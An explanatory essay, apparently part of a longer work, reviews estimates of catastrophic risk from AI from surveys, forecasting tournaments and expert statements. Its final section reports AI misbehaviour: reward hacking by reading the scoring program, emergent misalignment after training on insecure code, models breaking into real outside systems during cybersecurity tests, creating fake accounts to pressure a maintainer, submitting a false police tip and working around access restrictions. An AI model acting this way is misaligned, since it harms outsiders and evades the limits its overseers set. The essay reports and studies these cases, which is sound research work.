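The organisers of the 2023 survey warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect what AI does to the world. Respondents could also answer within seconds. Even Carlsmith, who wrote a whole report on the subject, found that his estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

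On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. They answered the first of the 2023 versions of the question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number.

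The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because moving up one range adds 20 points to the reported median. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

Newcomers were the most likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, but these numbers are too small to establish a trend. Some people may also have felt they ought to sound more worried after such a talk. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, although the answers were anonymous.

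Even before the talk, the audience's median was ten times that of the 2023 researchers. People who choose to attend a talk about AI killing everyone are not typical, the added instruction ruled out government action as a source of safety, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. The results don't show how much each of these contributed. But an hour of discussion raised newcomers' estimates by 12 percentage points on average, so their original estimates were not firm beliefs. The same may be true of an AI researcher who has spent years improving image recognition and has never had reason to consider how a takeover would work.

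### The same question put to language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first 2023 question, word for word. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers who answered the same question in 2023.

Kauk does not count the 241 models' answers as independent judgments, because they probably reflect the text developers used to train the models, including published polls of experts, and the choices developers made when aligning them. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Their close agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had reached their views separately.

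Simple copying might not explain all of Kauk's results. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model priced at three cents per million input tokens (the fragments of words that such systems process) put the risk at 7.0%, compared with 13.2% for one priced at $16. One explanation is that more capable models assess the danger more accurately. Another is that they more faithfully reproduce the views of people who write at length about AI risk. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. Extra time to reason barely changed the estimates, but it raised the worst case that models allowed for.

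Kauk also asked the models to choose the most likely cause of such a disaster from four options. They chose "rogue AI" in 88% of answers and malicious use by people in almost none. The prompt described rogue AI as including systems that pursue flawed objectives to extremes, so the category covers badly specified AI. These answers too may come from what people have written.

Kauk points out that people who consult these systems may get the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. The systems' answers could also influence later surveys of humans. A researcher who asks a chatbot before filling in the next questionnaire may write down 10%, and developers may later train new models on the published result.

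### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on the first large stage of training language models, resigned and explained why on X. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported his warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Hubinger, still at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

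*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because Williams's figure is conditional, his overall estimate could be lower than Irving's. For example, if he thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%.

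In his review of Carlsmith's report, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at 9%. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, he now puts the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, so he has probably become more worried, unless his estimate is higher only because it has no 2070 deadline or includes causes that Carlsmith's premises exclude.

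Several prominent people warned about loss of control without estimating deaths. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called such an event "entirely possible if we do not act" in an essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, wording that someone could sign whether they put the risk at 2% or 60%.

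The American public was receptive, but it had been worried before Coxon resigned. In an October 2025 YouGov survey described by SmarterArticles, 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. After the September statements, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. These polls help show what voters will support, but they add nothing to the evidence about how dangerous AI is, since most respondents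 know only what they got from the news.

### What one insider's number is worth

Hubinger is in a better position to judge than most people because he works on alignment at a leading company and can see systems and test results before the public does. His statement shows that at least one well-informed insider takes extinction seriously. It is much weaker evidence that the risk exceeds 10%, because others can't check the reasoning behind a bare number, and there are no past human extinctions to test his calibration against. If his estimate is based on private test results, publishing them would help others far more than the number does.

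Estimates this high are also common. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A company with hundreds of researchers therefore probably employs many who would say the same, as well as others who put the risk near zero. Journalists have more reason to report the first group. Hubinger's claim is stronger than the typical survey answer because he set a ten-year deadline and counted only extinction. Even so, one person's public statement is weak evidence of how many colleagues agree.

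Incentives affect these statements in both directions. Employees who own shares in an AI company stand to lose money if governments restrict it, so they have a reason to keep quiet about danger. But a company may gain if people think its products are powerful enough to be dangerous. Safety researchers need funders to take the risk seriously, and the people who worry most are the most likely to choose that work. Researchers who build AI systems may feel pressure to discount the risk, since few people want to believe that their own work could kill everyone. Kestin and Soares suggest that career choice may lower AI researchers' estimates for a similar reason.

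Coxon gave up a job to make his warning, so he had less to gain from it than someone defending an employer or applying for a grant. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. The usual way to encourage accuracy is to pay people for correct predictions, which doesn't work for human extinction because no one would be alive to collect.

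## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates

Organisers of a forecasting contest can get round this problem by paying people for something else, such as predicting one another's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded participants partly for such predictions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) presents the results.

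The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats to humanity, 32 of whom specialised in AI. They first answered the questions alone, then discussed their answers in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next they moved to mixed teams, and finally they read another team's arguments before settling on a forecast. Each team wrote up its reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for explanations that helped other people predict better.

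The experts were volunteers, and probably more worried about AI than their colleagues. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Roughly half of the experts also dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

### Rewarding answers that nobody can check yet

For every question with a date after 2030, participants gave their own estimate and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. This method, known as reciprocal scoring, let the organisers score these predictions as soon as everyone had replied.

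Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain why scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts might encourage accuracy. Suppose two teams of skilled forecasters must each predict the other's median forecast and cannot communicate. If each team expects the other to study the question and report an honest best guess, its best strategy is to study the question too. But the teams could also score well by agreeing on an arbitrary number beforehand, or by both picking the most obvious one, so the organisers need rules that make this difficult. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend treating such scores warily, as an imperfect substitute for checking forecasts against what happens.

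In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of the danger. That would be a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also more accurate about the distant future. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports some evidence that they are more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this extends to questions about 2100. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just know what their friends think. Reciprocal scoring, which grades people on how well they predict others' answers, would also reward members for expecting a mistake that the whole community makes.

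### Mass death and extinction

These are the median answers about AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
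| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The median superforecaster put the probability of mass death from AI by 2100 at about 2.1%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. Among the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores, the figures were 1.82% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The same top superforecasters gave 0.088% for extinction. Readers who remember superforecasters putting the risk from AI at around one in a thousand are probably remembering an estimate for extinction.

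The question's wording can't explain a difference this large. A tenth of humanity is somewhat fewer than a billion people, which makes the event slightly more likely, but the five-year limit excludes slower disasters. The question also covered deaths that people cause with obedient AI. If AI takeover made up the same share of the total as in Christiano's estimates (11 points out of 20), the superforecasters' figure would fall from 2.13% to about 1.2%, still 12 times titotal's estimate.

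Superforecasters considered mass death between five and six times as likely as extinction, and AI experts considered it four times as likely. Both ratios are far closer to Greenblatt's, which is at least 1.7, than to titotal's 500. The teams' written explanations show why they gave the two outcomes different probabilities. Some of the main objections were about how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in remote places, which would not stop an AI from killing a tenth of humanity. Other objections apply to both outcomes, such as that people would defend themselves and that AI would improve security as well as threaten it. Participants arguing for a higher risk said that an AI might need to succeed only once, and that AIs fighting one another over resources could kill people as a side effect.

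Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause mass death by 2100, putting the nuclear risk at 4%, but thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. So people who gave low probabilities could still want more work on AI.

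All these figures include the possibility that nobody builds human-level AI this century. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, meaning that cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had changed the world as much as that would. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median for 2200 was 3%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6% for 2100 and was 7% for 2200.

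Nobody asked the same question about mass death, but if the superforecasters' 2.13% estimate for it rose by the same factor as their extinction estimate, it would become about 9%. This figure is only an illustration, since they might not raise both estimates equally, but it reflects the danger of human-level AI once it exists better than the unadjusted figure does.

### Why neither side persuaded the other

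Despite the prizes for persuasion, four months of discussion did little to change either group's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that people who were very worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

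The tournament also gave the worried experts and the superforecasters little opportunity to learn from each other. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly, according to his account quoted in the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he met, though he met only a small fraction of them. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype like that of earlier decades, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant recalled that by the time experts and superforecasters met, people had already been working for months and were putting in less effort.

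Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above the median of either group. The results persuaded him to lower it to 20–25%, but he did not lower it further because he found the sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey reported them, unconvincing. He also noted that the tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT. The institute contacted a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release, and most kept their estimates.

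### What the medians leave out

The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction was 0.38%, but their individual answers varied widely. In titotal's plot of those answers, the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. If the highest were 10%, the lowest would be one in a trillion. David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million was by far the lowest in the published reviews of Carlsmith's report, but at least a tenth of these answers were lower.

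The AI experts' estimates varied less. Apart from two much lower answers, their estimates for 2100 were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. Fifteen experts who study dangers to humanity in general agreed most closely, but their estimates still differed by a factor of ten or more. All the groups disagreed much more about 2030, for which the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction differed by a factor of roughly ten billion.

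Much of the disagreement at the bottom of the scale has little practical importance, and some of it may come from people having little practice at telling one in a million from one in a billion. If one of the 88 superforecasters who answered this question changed an estimate from one in a thousand to one in a trillion, the group's mean would fall by about a thousandth of a percentage point. If another went from 1% to 50%, the mean would rise by more than half a point. Neither change would affect the median, because neither person would cross the middle of the group. The median therefore doesn't measure how worried the more worried half are, which matters most to someone who gives every forecaster some weight.

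The institute's published margins of error don't capture this disagreement either. For superforecasters' estimates of extinction from any cause, the top of the 95% range is only about twice the bottom. That range describes uncertainty about the typical superforecaster's estimate, so it can be narrow even when every superforecaster is very unsure.

### The forecasters' record on AI

Enough time has passed to check some of the tournament's short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers 38 of the 172 questions, four of which concerned how well AI would do on difficult tests. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave to the results AI actually achieved:

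| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Understanding long passages (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. But both groups overestimated progress in clean energy, so they weren't simply assuming that technology changes slowly. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

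Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Those rules have an advantage on questions about rare events that don't happen. They would also have predicted, correctly so far, that AI would not kill a tenth of humanity, but they would give the same forecast even if such a catastrophe were imminent.

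The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero, so forecasters' short-range accuracy doesn't favour either side of the argument about 2100.

Superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress suggest that they also give too low a probability to human-level AI arriving this century, which is the first step in their estimate of the risk. Correcting that error would probably not make them pessimists, because even when told to assume that AI could replace human labour by 2070, they gave extinction by 2100 only a 1% chance, a sixth of the experts' figure. Their remaining optimism is about what goals such AI would have, how much power it could gain and how well people would respond. Their errors about AI's scores on mathematics tests are weak evidence that they are wrong about its goals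 or people's responses. Those errors may be more relevant to power, since someone who underestimates what AI can do in an exam could also underestimate what it could do in a conflict.

Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd also underestimated progress, predicting that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026.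 They reached 94% by September.

Some other forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Forecasters expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the best result was 40.7%. They did worst on a test of hacking skill, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%. Errors have less time to build up in a one-year forecast than in one made in 2022 about 2025 or, especially, one about 2100.

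The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between summer 2025 and a survey in April and May 2026, superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. Both groups gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the survey's panel would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group on these questions, so any remaining disagreement about danger can't be mainly due to disagreement about dates.

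AI systems may soon provide another set of forecasts. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but conditional forecasts are among the types still to be tested. Any estimate of whether AI will kill billions of people depends on several conditional forecasts, so good scores on ordinary questions don't yet show that AI systems can estimate this risk reliably.

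### Estimates from other forecasters

The institute put the question of mass death to its expert panel between May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, depending on how fast AI improves:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
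| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% is the closest these surveys come to an expert estimate of the chance of mass death if human-level AI arrives soon. Like the tournament's figures, it covers more than AI with the wrong goals. The 2% assumes that AI is still fairly limited in 2030, but the scenario doesn't rule out AI becoming far more capable afterwards.

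The newer panel's median of 10% under rapid progress is still lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, even though the 2022 figure did not assume rapid progress. The difference probably reflects who was asked more than growing optimism, because the organisers of the 2022 tournament recruited many people who already worked on threats to humanity. An estimate of one in a thousand is one-twentieth of the newer panel's median if progress is slow and one-hundredth if it is rapid.

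Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe this large from *any* cause by 2100 at 15%. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 a smaller AI-driven disaster would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. So superforecasters think AI will probably do serious harm. Panel members disagreed about whether such events would escalate until they killed a tenth of humanity, and some expected early ones to prompt protective laws in time. Titotal had the same disagreement with Soares and Yudkowsky about warning shots.

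Some good forecasters give higher estimates. Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with an excellent record in competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. This is not directly comparable with the tournament superforecasters' 2.13%, which is for mass death from AI of every kind. But if at least 43% of takeovers would kill a billion people, as Greenblatt's figures imply, Samotsvety's estimate gives at least an 11% chance of a billion deaths from takeover alone. That is about five times the superforecasters' figure and close to the AI experts' 12%.

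The tournament had a far larger sample than Samotsvety and offered rewards for accuracy. Samotsvety's members may have thought about AI for longer and understood the technology better, though this is an outsider's guess. They also work as a team, so their forecast is worth much less than several independent ones. Among the tournament's participants, short-range accuracy didn't predict views on long-range risk, so Samotsvety's record is not a strong reason to prefer its number, though it does show that forecasters with an excellent record can give a high estimate.

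### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again to find out why people disagreed, using an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people with opposing views. It recruited 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks both sides read background material, talked online and by video, and tried to identify exactly where they disagreed. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31.

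The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many participants attributed even these small changes to something other than the arguments they heard.

The sceptics' 0.12% is their estimate for an existential catastrophe, which the project defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the population stays below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Five billion deaths would not necessarily count, so the figure doesn't directly support a one-in-a-thousand chance of AI killing billions. The organisers also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant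 32%. The question wasn't limited to AI, so the sceptics' figure for AI alone should be lower than 1%. But 60% of humanity is nearly five billion people, and the chance of losing at least one billion must be higher.

Sceptics and concerned participants gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long list of tasks would still require people. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

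The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers extended the period to a thousand years and included more kinds of harm. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The concerned group put most of this risk before 2100, whereas the sceptics spread theirs more evenly. If the risk were the same in every century, 30% over a thousand years would be about 3.5% per century.

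The two sides substantially agree about whether AI could eventually go badly wrong, but the outcomes that count as going badly wrong don't all involve mass death. They include a world where everyone survives in misery and one where the population shrinks slowly because people have fewer children. The sceptics considered their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high, and many people on both sides said that nobody can confidently predict events so far in the future.

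These differences reflected two ways of reasoning about the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many animal species that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the results suggested that this came from their position rather than a preference for theory, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another reader thought that such arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, and that failing to persuade capable people with good track records is a strong sign that an argument isn't one of the exceptions.

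This second point would carry more weight if the sceptics had fully understood the argument they rejected. The institute judged that each side could summarise the other's case well. But a third reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's view left out the claim that humanity survives only if many things go right. The concerned group's own summary began with that claim, and Soares based his 77% on it.

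The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would become less worried if years passed without such a finding. The organisers expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair. They pointed out that if a single question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

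Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities turned out to be weak cruxes, so there was little reason to expect the surprises about AI's speed described above to bring the sides together. Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, but otherwise they were mostly waiting for different evidence. For the concerned participants, the most informative questions were about progress in alignment research. The sceptics wanted to know whether people would develop new lethal technologies and whether real AI systems would seek power in harmful ways. They said demonstrations would change their minds, though theoretical arguments rarely had.

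## Evidence from the behaviour of AI systems

Demonstrations of AI misbehaviour are easier to find now than in 2023, and there are enough cases for researchers to count them and run experiments on the causes. This evidence mainly concerns how likely an AI is to end up with goals its makers did not intend, and how it acts once it has them. It is much weaker evidence about mass death, since none of the systems involved killed anyone.

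### Cheating and its side effects

In 2025, METR measured how often o3, a model OpenAI released that year, engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) on one set of tasks and in 39 of 128 (30%) on another, including every attempt at one task. METR suspected that the rates differed so much because o3 could see the scoring program in the second set. When the task was to make a program run faster, for example, o3 found the correct answer already computed by the scoring program and submitted that.

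METR then asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user had wanted, and it answered no every time. METR counted only the cheating it detected, so the true rates may be higher. The rates also come from difficult technical tasks with automatic scoring, and most people use AI for other things.

Training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in other ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives insecure code without warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The effect did not appear when the model was trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for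 it for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

The researchers chose the eight questions partly because they drew striking answers. The rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions that they fixed in advance. The answers were also only words. In addition, no company would deliberately train a product on thousands of examples of sabotage.

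A company might do something similar by accident, though, if its training rewards cheating. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training where they knew it could cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to reason about harmful goals, although the training had rewarded neither. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks that it did on its own.

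In the same experiment, the researchers added a line to the instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. As with the computer security class, the effect of the training depended on whether the behaviour seemed acceptable in context. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce broad misalignment, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens, because the researchers supplied the documents and picked the vulnerable tasks.

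The probability these results suggest for the second link in the chain depends on how large a fault counts as bad specification. If any unintended goal counts, the probability is close to 100%, because current systems already have some. A forecaster who puts it at 20% must mean something more serious, such as goals that would lead a human-level system to work against people for a long time. No experiment has measured how common such goals are.

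### Break-ins and other real-world incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies found that their models had done serious damage to outsiders, or could have. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A much longer assessment, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth incident, from January.

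All four happened in cybersecurity tests in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test and left the connection open. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards against hacking that its released models have, which is normal for such tests.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it identified the accounts as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task, failed, and then broke into outside systems.

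Anthropic first called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet they could see was a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

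Anthropic reached this view partly by rerunning the models from partway through each incident with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked far less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model carried on in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

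In these four cases, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between AIs and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Like the boat in the lagoon, the models pursued the goal they were given, though they were far more capable and their actions involved other people's computers. In MacAskill's terms, the cases add a good deal of evidence that capable systems are imperfectly aligned, but little that they are catastrophically misaligned, meaning that they would disempower humanity if they could.

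In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. Nobody was harmed. But the model deceived a stranger to complete an exercise, and the same method would also be useful for much larger aims.

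Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes much less severe actions. Models submitted forms they should not have, ran commands on outside servers, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Most of this was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. In the best-known example, described in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its job was to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. Almost any person would have used common sense to fill this small gap in the instructions.

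We can't calculate a rate of misbehaviour from these incidents. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the same four incidents of that severity, but in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to attack anyone. In an Anthropic simulation that gave models the chance, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Each time the newer models did harm, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Nobody knows how often they would do the same in the real world.

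The setting also makes the behaviour look more common than it is. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that cybersecurity tests favour persistence and finding ways round obstacles. A model that has spent 30 hours trying to break into computers, as instructed, is in an unusual position, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. However, its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The assessments are also largely a company's account of its own products, though Anthropic has given METR wide access to investigate the four incidents independently.

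### Is it enough for an AI to understand what people want?

Many early arguments about AI risk drew on stories about wishes that come true in terrible ways. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a machine that can bring about any outcome its user describes. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks it to get her as far from the building as possible. The building explodes and flings her body into the air. To get what he wanted, he would have had to list everything he cared about, but human values are too complicated to list in this way.

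A modern language model would interpret this request correctly. The man would not have to specify that he wants his mother alive, and the model would probably tell him to call the fire brigade. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should make people less worried than they were before such systems existed, because developers no longer need to write down human values. They can ask a model whether an outcome is good, get an answer about as sensible as most people's, and use such answers to train other models. Anthropic and others already do this, using one model to grade another's behaviour against written principles.

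Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and that the difficulty was making it care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI with the goal of making people happy might put electrodes in their brains, even if it knew that its makers meant something else, because its goal would be happiness as they had defined it.

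Barnett replied that people had thought it hard to produce any usable statement of human values, and that this part of the problem now looked much easier. He said he had not accused anyone of expecting a stupid superintelligence. The two sides can therefore agree about what language models know and still disagree about how much of the original worry depended on the difficulty of stating human values.

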